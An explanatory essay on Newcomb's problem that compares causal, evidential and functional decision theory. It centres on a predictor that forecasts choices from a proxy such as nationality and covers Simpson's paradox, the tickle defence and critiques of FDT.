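# Fooling a predictor by imitating the feature it reads: the faked Scottish accent and other stand-in variables

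## Newcomb's problem and the features a predictor reads

A predictor is a person or system that forecasts someone's choice and acts on the forecast, such as an insurer setting a premium or a shop assistant deciding whom to serve first. Few predictors can observe a person's thoughts, so most rely on features that tend to accompany the behaviour, such as age, past purchases or manner of speech. People can mislead such a predictor if they can display the feature without being what it suggests. Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment from decision theory (the study of how a rational person should choose), offers a simple setting for studying this. In it, a large sum of money depends on what a predictor expected the chooser to do. In one variant the predictor relies on nationality, and an English person might profit from faking a Scottish accent.

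### The two boxes

The chooser faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with a long record of success forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left the box empty if it was two-boxing. The predictor has now gone, and the chooser knows all of this.

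| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in a 1969 paper, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Nozick made both boxes opaque. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) makes the $1,000 visible to simplify the explanation, as most writers now do. This doesn't change the structure of the problem.

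Nozick returned to the problem in 1974, when Gardner gave him the mathematical games column of *Scientific American* to answer readers' letters. In that column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, he set out two arguments. According to the expected-utility argument, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen the choice, so someone who takes only the opaque box will almost certainly get the million, while someone who takes both will almost certainly get $1,000. According to the dominance argument, the million is already either in the box or not, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case.

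The table above supports the dominance argument, because two-boxing pays more than one-boxing in each column. But if we relabel the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither choice pays more in both columns. The payoffs are the same in both tables, so the disagreement must be about which probabilities a chooser should assign to them.

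Of the first 148 readers who wrote in, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The other 22 proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up. A few writers said that if the predictor was still observing them while they thought the problem over, they would try to settle on one box, and some hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick commented that they underestimated the predictor.

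### Three theories of choice

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* characterises it as the view that the way an outcome's probability depends on the act must be causal and not merely evidential. Nothing the chooser does now can change what is in the box, so a follower of CDT assigns the same probability, q, to its being full whichever act she is weighing. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so she takes both boxes whatever q is. Nozick stressed that a convinced two-boxer believes she will end up with only $1,000 and still thinks that taking both is best.

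Nozick supported this way of thinking with a parallel case. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that causes both an early, painful death and a leaning towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing baseball would be evidence that he lacks the gene. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to give up the academic life for that reason, since the son's choice of career cannot change who his father is.

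Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by how good an outcome one should expect, given that one performs it. Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, trace its difference from causal decision theory (CDT) to a single term in the formula for expected utility. K stands for the facts the act cannot causally influence, which in Newcomb's problem are the contents of the opaque box. CDT weights each possible K by its unconditional probability, Pr(K), while EDT uses Pr(K | A), its probability given that one performs act A. One-boxing is strong evidence that the opaque box is full, so EDT recommends it. David Lewis objected that this amounts to managing the news instead of changing the world. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis that EDT is flawed, but they doubt that Newcomb's problem proves it, partly because philosophers still dispute the right answer.

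*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes functional decision theory (FDT) as an alternative to causal and evidential decision theory. Under FDT, a person should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or modeled. The paper illustrates this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will almost certainly show 7336 too, though neither affects the other. On this account, a good predictor has a model of the chooser's reasoning, and the model will nearly always have already reached the conclusion she reaches. A follower of FDT facing a 99% reliable predictor therefore takes one box, because that box is 99% likely to be full if she one-boxes and 99% likely to be empty if she two-boxes.

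A follower of FDT does not treat every correlation this way. Suppose that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. A follower of FDT who enjoys smoking will smoke, because a lesion contains no model of anyone's decision. MacAskill, a critic of FDT, compares the three theories in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He writes that only causal effects matter in CDT, every correlation matters in EDT, and in FDT a select few non-causal correlations matter as well as the causal effects. Exactly which correlations belong to that few is not yet settled. Levinstein and Soares, who defend FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, acknowledge that a full specification needs a theory of logical counterfactuals (what would be the case if a procedure gave an output that it does not give) and a theory of when two algorithms are similar.

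### How accurate the predictor must be

For a follower of CDT the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant. For a follower of EDT it matters, though the bar is remarkably low. Suppose that the predictor is equally reliable about both sorts of chooser, and let p be the probability of a correct forecast given either choice. The expected payoffs are:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000

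One-boxing is better when 2,000,000p exceeds 1,001,000, or when p is above 0.5005. At 50.05%, the two options are worth $500,500 each. At 90%, the figure Schmidtz and Wright use, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. Many of the one-boxers who wrote to *Scientific American* found the same cutoff by this calculation. The calculation assumes that a dollar is worth as much to a millionaire as to anyone else, and Nozick noted that other valuations of money would move the threshold.

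The assumption that the predictor is equally reliable for one-boxers and two-boxers also matters. If a is the probability that a one-boxer finds the box full and b is the probability that a two-boxer does, a follower of EDT takes one box when a exceeds b by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. We may learn little about that difference from the predictor's overall accuracy. If 90% of people one-box and the predictor fills the box for everyone, it is right 90% of the time. But a and b are both 1, so even a follower of EDT should take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

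Schmidtz and Wright report a related warning that Isaac Levi gave in 1975. "Right 90% of the time" may mean that 90% of the people predicted to one-box did so, or that the predictor foresaw 90% of those who one-boxed. Neither figure entails the other, and the calculation above requires the second.

### Three ways to forecast a choice

Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the predictor makes its forecast. A predictor is a rule that turns observed features of a person into a forecast, and the forecast determines whether the million goes into the box. Predictors can use very different features.

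One method is to simulate the person's reasoning. The predictor learns enough about the chooser to model how she thinks, runs the model on the two-box problem, and predicts the choice it produces. Yudkowsky and Soares have this method in mind, and they allow the model to be a mental picture, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. If the chooser's reasoning had led to a different choice, a good model of it would have produced that choice too.

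Another method is to look for signs of a disposition, a settled tendency to choose in a certain way that exists before the choice. This doesn't require the predictor to simulate the chooser's reasoning. MacAskill mentions a predictor who knows how the chooser has acted in the past, and such a record is a natural sign of a disposition. Nozick's example is harder to classify. He imagined the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains to check a theory of human psychology. The student could use those measurements to detect a disposition or to run a simulation.

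A predictor can also read a trait that involves no reasoning about boxes. MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and that the predictor may know only whether the chooser is Scottish or English. He also describes a case in which the predictor paints the clear box green because green is the chooser's favourite colour and she will struggle not to pick it up. The predictor is then using her taste to push her towards the choice it forecast.

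You can't always tell which method a predictor uses from its results. Suppose 900 of 1,000 Scots one-box, and 100 of 1,000 English people do. A predictor who fills the box only for Scots correctly predicts 900 of the 1,000 one-boxers and 900 of the 1,000 two-boxers. A predictor who simulates each person, and is wrong about one in ten one-boxers and one in ten two-boxers, has the same record. So does a predictor who reads people's dispositions, if half the people are disposed to one-box, half are disposed to two-box, and one in ten of each group acts against their disposition. With each of these predictors, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000.

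The mistakes, however, affect different people. The nationality rule is wrong about the two-boxing Scots and the one-boxing English, and it would be wrong about the same people again if they made the same choices. The economist William Bamberger touched on the underlying difficulty in a letter that Nozick quoted. He wrote that the one-boxer's calculation compares the average payoff of people who take one box with that of people who take two, when the question is what a given individual would get from each choice. Nozick accepted that this was the problem and replied that the hard part is working out the individual's probabilities.

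### What a forecast depends on and what it is worth

The *target* is what the predictor forecasts, which in Newcomb's problem is the person's choice. A *proxy* is a feature that the predictor uses in place of the target because the two tend to go together. A feature is a *predictive variable* if changing it alone changes the forecast. An *informative feature* is one whose value changes the probability of the target.

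The example of an assistant in a watch shop shows how these differ. He wants to know which visitors will buy a watch (the target), and he looks at whether they are wearing suits (the proxy). On a typical day, 40 of his 100 visitors wear suits and 20 of those buy a watch, while only 6 of the other 60 do. The suit is an informative feature because visitors who wear one have a 50% chance of buying, compared with 10% for the rest. It is also his predictive variable, even if he believes he is judging wealth, because dressing a penniless visitor in a suit would change his forecast. A visitor's bank balance may well be informative too, but he cannot see it, so changing it would not affect his forecast.

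Now an office opens across the street, and 160 of its staff, all in suits, come in at lunchtime to look round without buying anything. Of the 200 suited visitors, 20 now buy something. That is 10%, the same rate as among everyone else, so a suit no longer helps predict who will buy. If the assistant has not noticed, he still uses the suit as his predictive variable and hurries over to the office workers, although none of them set out to fool him.

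Whether a feature is predictive thus depends on the predictor's rule, while whether it is informative depends on the people the predictor applies the rule to, and either can change without the other. A predictor who fills the box for everyone has no predictive variable, since no change in a person would alter the forecast. If a predictor wants to sort people by nationality but can only hear their voices, the predictive variable is accent.

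## Choosing when the predictor knows only your nationality

MacAskill introduced the nationality example in his 2019 essay *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A chooser in front of the boxes can still change her mind but not her nationality, which makes it easier to say what she should do.

### Why the averages mislead

Take again the 1,000 Scots and 1,000 English people, with a predictor who fills the opaque box only for Scots.

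| | Number of people | Each receives |
|---|---|---|
| Scots who one-box | 900 | $1,000,000 |
| Scots who two-box | 100 | $1,001,000 |
| English who one-box | 100 | $0 |
| English who two-box | 900 | $1,000 |

One-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, yet within each nation the two-boxers are exactly $1,000 ahead.

The averages differ so much because nine in ten one-boxers are Scots, compared with one in ten two-boxers, and being Scottish is worth $1,000,000 here. This gives the one-boxers an $800,000 advantage, but their choice costs them $1,000, leaving the observed gap of $799,000. If each group were half Scottish and half English, one-boxers would average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

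So a person who knows her nationality and the predictor's rule should take both boxes. Suppose an English two-boxer notices how rich the one-boxers are and decides to take only one box. Her box is still empty, so she goes home with nothing instead of $1,000. If all 900 English two-boxers did the same, the predictor would fill no extra boxes and they would lose $900,000 in total.

Scots who one-box are also making a mistake. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a forum essay that defends a modified FDT, describes such a Scot as treating the predictor as cleverer than it is. She gets $1,000,000 but could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. If every Scot realised this and took both, nationality would remain the predictive variable, since the predictor would still fill the box for Scots, but it would be a much weaker guide to who one-boxes.

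### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The serious argument behind it is that people who one-box in Newcomb's problem predictably end up with more money than people who two-box, and a theory of rational choice that predictably leaves its followers poorer looks like a bad theory. Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) defends EDT partly on these grounds.

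*Why ain'cha rich?*, Wolfgang Schwarz's commentary on Ahmed's book, gives the standard reply that one-boxers end up richer because they had better options. A one-boxer who leaves with $1,000,000 could have taken $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 could otherwise have had only nothing. Schwarz compares the argument to telling people to fly First Class because First Class passengers are rich.

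According to Schwarz, Ahmed accepts that two-boxing is best given what is already in the box, but thinks this is irrelevant. Their disagreement is about whom we should compare. Ahmed compares people who have the same information when they choose, while Schwarz compares people for whom everything relevant outside their control is the same, including the contents of the box. Schwarz concedes that he can't justify his comparison without begging the question, and he thinks Ahmed can't either.

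This dispute makes no difference if the chooser knows her nationality. She can already infer from what she knows whether the box is full, so Ahmed's comparison, like Schwarz's, compares Scots with Scots and English with English. Two-boxers get $1,000 more in each comparison. The $900,000 average is therefore no reason for her to one-box, even on Ahmed's reading of the statistics.

The taunt also works against EDT in a case Schwarz takes from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether the bet will win. If followers of EDT hear that they will win, they back the Red Sox, since winning $2 beats winning $1. If they hear that they will lose, they still back the Red Sox, since losing $1 beats losing $2. They therefore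 lose 70 cents a bet on average, while followers of CDT back the Yankees and gain 70 cents.

Ahmed replies that, given what the bettor has just heard, the Red Sox bet is foreseeably better each time. This fits his view that we should compare people with the same information, but it also means that we can't tell which theory is right from long-run wealth alone.

### Screening off

EDT recommends one-boxing only if the choice is evidence about the contents of the box. For a person who knows her nationality, it isn't. A known fact *screens off* a choice from a forecast when, given the fact, the choice tells us nothing more about the forecast. Here nationality screens off the choice:

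P(full | nationality, choice) = P(full | nationality)

The predictor looks only at nationality, so among people of one nation, one-boxers are no more likely than two-boxers to find a full box. The probability of a full box is 1 for Scots and 0 for the English, whatever they choose. For a Scot, EDT therefore values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000. For an English person, the values are $0 and $1,000. EDT recommends taking both boxes in each case, as CDT does.

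Two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more when the predictor sometimes misreads nationality, as long as its errors are unrelated to the choice. Suppose it misreads one passport in twenty, equally often for one-boxers and two-boxers. A Scot's box is then full with probability 0.95 whichever choice she makes, so one-boxing has an expected value of $950,000 and two-boxing $951,000.

Now consider a foundling who has no idea whether she is Scottish or English, and who regards herself as a typical member of the population. She starts with a 50% credence in each. If she one-boxes, the probability that she is Scottish becomes

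P(Scottish | one-box) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

By the same calculation, the probability is 0.1 if she two-boxes. EDT values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, the same figures as the population averages. CDT keeps the probability at 0.5 for both options and recommends two-boxing, by $501,000 to $500,000. The foundling faces the same predictor as the Scots and the English, and the theories disagree again only because she lacks a piece of information.

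Suppose the foundling follows EDT and has her birth certificate in a sealed envelope. She prefers one box while the envelope is closed, but she knows that she will prefer both if she opens it, whether she reads "Scottish" or "English". Schwarz's *Preference Reflection* discusses an argument for two-boxing which starts from your knowing in advance that some information about the box would make you prefer both. A follower of EDT can answer that she has to choose with the information she has. MacAskill similarly says that he would hope his child followed EDT or FDT if he did not know what was in the boxes, but CDT if he knew and she didn't.

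In a case that Isaacs and Levinstein call Optional Newcomb, a follower of EDT pays $1 to avoid learning what is in the opaque box. She foresees that she would two-box once she knew, and that a reliable predictor would have predicted this and left the box empty.

EDT switches from two-boxing to one-boxing if the foundling has even a small doubt that she is English. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she is Scottish. One-boxing would raise that chance to about 0.9%, for an expected payoff of about $8,900, while two-boxing has an expected payoff of about $1,100. A chance of roughly 1 in 8,900 is enough for the switch, because the prize in the opaque box is so much larger than the sure $1,000.

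But doubt about how the predictor classifies someone gives EDT a reason to recommend one box only if her choice is evidence about the classification. A woman with English parents who was born in Glasgow and grew up in Leeds may know all of this without knowing whether the predictor counts her as Scottish. Her choice is no evidence of how the predictor defines a Scot. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that it counts her as Scottish, the chance is 50% whether she takes one box or two, so EDT recommends taking both.

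### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational person could make her choice uninformative without knowing the trait the predictor reads, as long as she knew her own reasons. This argument is called the "tickle defence" of EDT, after a thought experiment in which you feel a tickle in your little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once you have noticed whether the tickle is there, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box.

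Real choosers get no such tickle, but Eells thought that they always know their own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge, which philosophers call a *metatickle*, serves the same purpose. Khan (2023) sets out the argument step by step in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let C be a common cause of the choice and the state of the world, A the act, S the state, and T a full description of the chooser's beliefs and desires.

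1. The cause can affect a rational person's act only through her beliefs and desires. Given those, the cause makes no further difference to what she does: P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not-C).
2. She knows her beliefs and desires, so she can take T as given. For her, P(A | C) = P(A | not-C).
3. Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so her act is no evidence about the cause: P(C | A) = P(C | not-A).
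4. The act was evidence about the state only because it was evidence about the cause. It is therefore no evidence about the state either: P(S | A and T) = P(S | T).

EDT then agrees with CDT. In medical cases such as the smoking lesion, a person who notices that she loves smoking already has evidence that she has the lesion, and refraining would give her no reason to think it less likely.

To see how this helps the foundling, suppose that nationality affects people's choices only through an early leaning towards taking one box, which they can notice before they decide. 90% of Scots and 10% of the English have this leaning. Nearly everyone acts on it, and the few exceptions are equally common in the two nations. If the foundling notices the leaning, she knows before choosing that she is 90% likely to be Scottish. One-boxing is then worth $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000. If she notices no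 leaning, the figures are $100,000 and $101,000. She should take both boxes in either case, even though she still doesn't know her nationality.

Eells also assumed that the common cause does not alter the chooser's decision rule. This may not hold for nationality, since Scots might one-box because Scottish schools teach EDT. A foundling who knew her beliefs and desires would then also have to know which rule she was following, and why, before her choice stopped being evidence.

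Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, report that Eells's 1982 defence relied on the further assumption that the common cause forms a "conjunctive fork" with its effects, meaning that the effects are independent of each other once we know whether the cause is present. The nationality example satisfies this by construction, since the box and the choice are independent within each nation. Eells and Sober then defended EDT without the assumption.

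### How much people know about their reasons

*Realistic Newcomb Problems*, Schwarz's commentary on an earlier chapter of the book, reports that Ahmed endorses the tickle defence for medical cases. He uses it to show that EDT doesn't make the silly recommendation to avoid harmless cigarettes. But he still favours one-boxing in Newcomb's original problem, so he disagrees with Eells about how far the defence extends.

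Schwarz's own objection is that decision theory asks people to choose the act with the highest expected utility given their actual beliefs and desires, but doesn't require them to know what those are. He offers a revised smoking case. A gene causes cancer and also, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. You lack the gene but don't know this, and you can't tell by introspection how strong your desire is. If you refrain from smoking, you can be confident that you are not a carrier, so EDT tells you to refrain, while CDT tells you to smoke. Schwarz thinks the case seems coherent, but he isn't fully convinced.

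Ahmed suggests that a person would learn about her desire through deliberation, when she finds herself deciding to smoke. Schwarz replies that this knowledge comes too late, because smoking would still be bad news while she is undecided, and once she is certain to smoke, she has already decided.

David Lewis had made a broader objection. He accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge could not face a Newcomb problem, but he wanted a theory that also advised people who are only partly rational. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, answers that we can compare the best versions of two theories without asking whether real people can follow them. This is a fair reply if the question is which theory is correct, but it is less help to the foundling, who may lack the self-knowledge that the best version of EDT requires.

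Huttegger takes more seriously a problem that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in deliberation itself. Suppose a follower of EDT begins to lean towards taking one box. As she becomes surer of her choice, it gives her less evidence about the million, and the extra $1,000 starts to look attractive. She then becomes a little less inclined to one-box, so her choice becomes informative again and one-boxing regains its appeal. In Skyrms's model, she can get stuck just short of certainty that she will one-box, and she ends up two-boxing only if she was strongly inclined to it at the start.

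Huttegger objects that she has stopped thinking too soon. As long as her choice is still evidence about the box, she has more to learn about her own attitudes. He lets her deliberation continue until the probability of a full box is the same given either choice, and shows that she then becomes certain to two-box. But he does not claim that deliberation always gets this far. It can fail to if she believes that the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions.

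Even a successful tickle defence makes EDT and CDT agree only in some problems. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* points out that the defence leads to the right act when that act is better in every state, but that other Newcomb-like problems have no such act. Khan finds this difficulty in Death in Damascus, where Death is good at predicting which of two cities a woman will be in. As soon as she decides on one city, the other looks safer. The nationality example avoids the difficulty because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether you are Scottish or English.

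### When the predictor reads a gene

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* also describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor checks for a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing. The essay recommends taking both boxes and hoping to have the right gene. CDT gives the same advice. Suppose half the population carry the gene, 99.9% of carriers two-box, and 99.9% of non-carriers one-box. A follower of EDT who knows nothing else about herself then values one-boxing at $999,000 and two-boxing at $2,000.

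As with nationality, a person who has seen her genetic test results should two-box according to EDT, since the gene screens off her choice. In practice, though, most people know their nationality, and hardly anyone would know whether she had this gene. Without the test, a follower of EDT can rely only on the tickle defence, and whether it works depends on how the gene influences people.

If the gene acts through a desire that its carriers can feel, the defence works as it did for the foundling's leaning. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a harder smoking case, in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. The equivalent here would be a gene that made people fail when they tried to take the second box. Ahmed answers, and Schwarz agrees, that the person in van Fraassen's case is choosing only whether to try to smoke, and that trying is no evidence about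 the gene.

A gene that worked through an unconscious desire, or through the reasoning itself, would be more troublesome, and we would need to know who the 99.9% figure describes. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a forum essay about a similar puzzle with a soda and a choice of ice cream, makes its advice depend on whether earlier subjects knew, as we do, that the two were connected. If earlier choosers had never heard of the gene, they may have followed their first impulse, and the figure is weak evidence about someone who knows the set-up and thinks it through. But if they knew everything she knows, reasoned as carefully as she does, and still matched their genes 999 times in 1,000, then whatever she concludes is evidence about her gene, however carefully she reasons.

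### When the predictor knows more than you do

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) considers a predictor that has all the chooser's data and perhaps more. The predictor works out the probability that she will one-box and fills the box with that probability. Hoang ranks her options by expected reward given each choice, as EDT does. He concludes that she should two-box if she thinks the extra data would not make the predictor much better at forecasting her choice, and one-box if she thinks they make it almost omniscient.

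A predictor who knows only that you are English has no advantage over you if you know it too. The foundling's predictor has one fact that she lacks, and for EDT that fact matters a great deal unless she can see how it affects her choice. A predictor's advantage therefore depends on whether any of its facts would still help forecast the choice after we account for everything the chooser knows, not on how many facts it has.

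People can also be unsure which feature the predictor reads, and they may not be able to work it out from its record of accuracy. Suppose an English woman is almost certain that the predictor uses nationality, but allows a small chance, r, that it simulates her and is right 90% of the time whichever choice she makes. Her choice is then some evidence about what is in the box, even given her nationality. One-boxing raises the probability of a full box by 0.8 × r, so EDT recommends it when r is above 1 in 800. At 1 in 100, one-boxing is worth $9,000 to her and two-boxing $2,000. If she follows EDT, she will take one box, even though she is 99% sure that her being English means it is empty.

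## Whether it should matter how the prediction is made

A foundling who follows EDT and doesn't know her nationality treats a predictor who reads her nationality the same as one who simulates her, because her choice is equally good evidence about the box in both cases. If she follows FDT instead, she takes one box only if the prediction depends on the output of her decision procedure, so she needs to know how the predictor works as well as how often it is right. MacAskill thinks this is a flaw in FDT, and several of the theory's defenders replied in the comments under his essay, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*.

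### Predictors that do not model the chooser

MacAskill argues that a predictor can usually forecast a person's choice without running her reasoning or anything like it, for example by using her nationality. The predictor also doesn't have to be very reliable, since anything better than chance is enough to create a Newcomb problem. On the most natural reading, FDT treats these forecasts as mere statistical correlations and recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. FDT would therefore two-box in the great majority of Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a main reason for adopting FDT.

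If the foundling follows FDT, she takes one box when facing a predictor who simulates her and both boxes when facing one who reads her nationality, even if the two predictors have the same track record.

MacAskill considers two ways of loosening FDT that might avoid this. The first requires only that the predictor run an algorithm similar to the chooser's, but a predictor who knows only that the chooser is English isn't running anything similar to the chooser's reasoning. The second requires that the forecast be "subjunctively dependent" on the choice, meaning it would have been different if the chooser's procedure had given a different output. But a procedure's output is a mathematical fact, so we would have to say what follows if a mathematical falsehood were true. When MacAskill tries to imagine a world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he imagines one with no atoms or electrons, and that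 doesn't help the chooser decide between boxes.

Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a *counterpossible*. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, lists the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles among the main challenges for FDT. MacAskill calls FDT a "promissory note" until someone supplies such a theory.

Abram Demski, who defends a family of theories that includes FDT, agrees that the difficulty is serious but doubts that other theories avoid it. CDT also takes a description of the causal structure as given and provides no method for learning it. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays a game against an exact simulation of itself. The robot might learn more easily that it controls the copy's moves than that the two run on separate computers and have no causal effect on each other.

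This is a reasonable point about robots and their copies, but it doesn't put the theories on an equal footing in the nationality case. Nobody needs a theory of causation to see that choosing a box can't change where someone was born. FDT's implications are less obvious, as another of Demski's examples shows.

### Evidential and functional problems

Demski also questions whether FDT's supporters ever wanted to one-box in every Newcomb problem. A problem can be *evidential*, meaning that the choice is evidence about what is in the box, without being *functional*, meaning that the contents depend on the output of the chooser's decision procedure, and vice versa.

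In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for instance, both boxes are clear, and the predictor puts in the million if it expects the chooser to leave the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million. Once she has looked, her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents, so EDT recommends taking both. FDT recommends taking one, because a good model of her reasoning will already have produced the same decision. In his 2018 review *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers two-boxing the rational choice because it guarantees $1,000 more, though he grants that almost everyone who one-boxes leaves with a million.

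The foundling's problem is evidential but not functional. Demski thinks that when a predictor relies on evidence as weak as nationality, it isn't clear that we want to take one box, so FDT's advice to take both need not count against it.

Demski then suggests how her choice might matter after all. Suppose 10% of Scots grew up with a particular fairy tale, and this is connected with why they two-box. When one of them considers what would happen if she took one box, she may have to suppose that the others who grew up with the tale would too. The predictor might then have formed a different view of Scots, though he adds that a change of 10% may not be enough.

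With the numbers used so far, it wouldn't be. If the 100 two-boxers among the 1,000 Scots are the readers of the tale and they all switched, every Scot would be a one-boxer. But the predictor already fills the box for Scots, so each reader would lose $1,000. If a tenth of the English switched instead, English one-boxers would rise only from 100 to 200 in 1,000.

A shared fairy tale could change the prediction if the numbers were closer. Suppose that 45% of Scots one-box and that the predictor fills the box for any nation in which most people do. If the tale's readers all switched to one-boxing, the share would rise to 55% and the predictor would fill the box for every Scot. A reader who didn't know the figures would break even by one-boxing if there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that her group was decisive, because she would be giving up $1,000 for that chance of $1,000,000. FDT could therefore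 recommend one-boxing even against a predictor who knows only her nationality, as long as it formed its view of Scots by watching people who reason as she does. But to apply this, she would have to know which people reason as she does, and there is no agreed way to determine that in FDT.

Another commenter suggests a simpler test based on whether the predictor uses features you can control. If it responds to your decision, you should one-box to make a full box more likely. If it responds to whether you are Scottish, you should take the extra $1,000. This commenter sees a simulation as just a realistic way to make the forecast depend on the decision. Others in the thread go further and see it as a point in FDT's favour that it two-boxes when the predictor goes by nationality, and one of them would be worried if FDT recommended anything else.

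The test makes clear why a follower of FDT cares how the prediction is made, but it won't persuade a follower of CDT. She thinks that once the predictor has left, she controls none of the features it used, including the output of a simulation of her.

### When a regularity turns into a predictor

MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction, although FDT treats them very differently. He imagines a physical process, S, which, like the smoking lesion, has two effects: it makes people tend to one-box and causes the money to be in the box. Since nobody is predicting anything, FDT recommends taking both boxes. He then supposes that S affects the money through an agent, who looks at S, sees that it will make the chooser one-box, and puts the million in. Followers of FDT would presumably now want to take one box. MacAskill finds it arbitrary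 that adding the agent should matter so much.

MacAskill adds that we could vary how well the go-between understands what it is doing, from not at all to completely, and at some point FDT would switch from taking two boxes to taking one. We could also leave out the go-between and make S itself slightly more complicated and more like an agent at each step, until it was a predictor. He finds it very implausible that one tiny physical change in this series should determine how many boxes to take.

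Several commenters reply that sharp switches occur whenever people pick the best of several options. If one of two hotels gradually raises its price, you will eventually switch to the other, just as you will eventually buy insurance if the risk of an accident gradually rises. Demski points out that the same thing happens in ordinary expected-utility theory when one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1.

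The English woman who suspects that she may be facing a simulator is an example. If she follows FDT, she switches abruptly to one-boxing when the chance of a simulator reaches 1 in 800, the same point as under EDT. The two options are worth the same at that point and their values change smoothly around it, so a mistake close to it costs her little. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, one-boxing costs her only $200 on average.

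This answers MacAskill if the chooser is gradually becoming surer that she faces a simulator, but not if she knows every physical detail of the series. Suppose each mechanism in the series either counts as running her algorithm or doesn't. Then the one tiny change that makes a mechanism count will move FDT's valuation of one-boxing from $1,000 less than two-boxing to $799,000 more. In the hotel example, this would be like the price itself jumping by hundreds of thousands of dollars because someone changed a light bulb.

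Demski observes that a tiny physical change can also make a large difference to the causal structure, and so to CDT's advice. Cutting the wire to a lamp is an everyday example. But the lamp then stays dark, whereas in MacAskill's series the same people could find the same sums in their boxes before and after the change. To avoid the jump in its advice, FDT would need to let a forecast depend on a decision by degrees. It would then need a measure of similarity between algorithms, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes is missing.

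One commenter has a better answer to the go-between example. S is settled before the decision, whether or not an agent looks at it. An agent who reads S is like one who reads the results of a genetic test, so FDT should recommend taking both boxes with or without the go-between. If this is right, adding the go-between doesn't change FDT's recommendation, and there is no jump to explain. But the reply also means that FDT takes both boxes against more predictors, and MacAskill's other complaint was about such cases.

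### Pragmatic FDT

The forum essay on pragmatic FDT from July 2026, which was also the source of the 99.9% gene case, tries to manage without a theory of counterpossibles. Its author doesn't ask whether two processes are running the same algorithm in some deep sense. They count as equivalent if we can turn one into the other by relabelling inputs and outputs. Let f be the function that takes each situation the chooser might face to what she would do in it, let g be the corresponding function for some other process, and let φ be the relabelling. The two match if

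g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹

In words, translate g's input into the chooser's terms, apply f, and translate the result back. Mathematicians call such a relabelling an *isomorphism*.

MacAskill described a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. He argued that there is no fact about whether the two calculators run the same algorithm, because it depends on what the sign means abroad. Pragmatic FDT requires only that adding or removing the sign turns one calculator's answers into the other's. The match can also be rough and partial. For example, a simulation that says "une boîte" matches a chooser who takes one box, however she picks it up.

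A follower of pragmatic FDT decides in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT would recommend in each situation she might face. This is her baseline.
2. She searches for other processes that probably match her own decision function, and whose match she could use to her advantage.
3. For each match, she finds the best way to act, supposing that the other process does the corresponding thing. She compares this with how well the baseline would do on the same supposition.
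4. She adopts the plan with the largest advantage. If no plan beats the baseline, she follows CDT.

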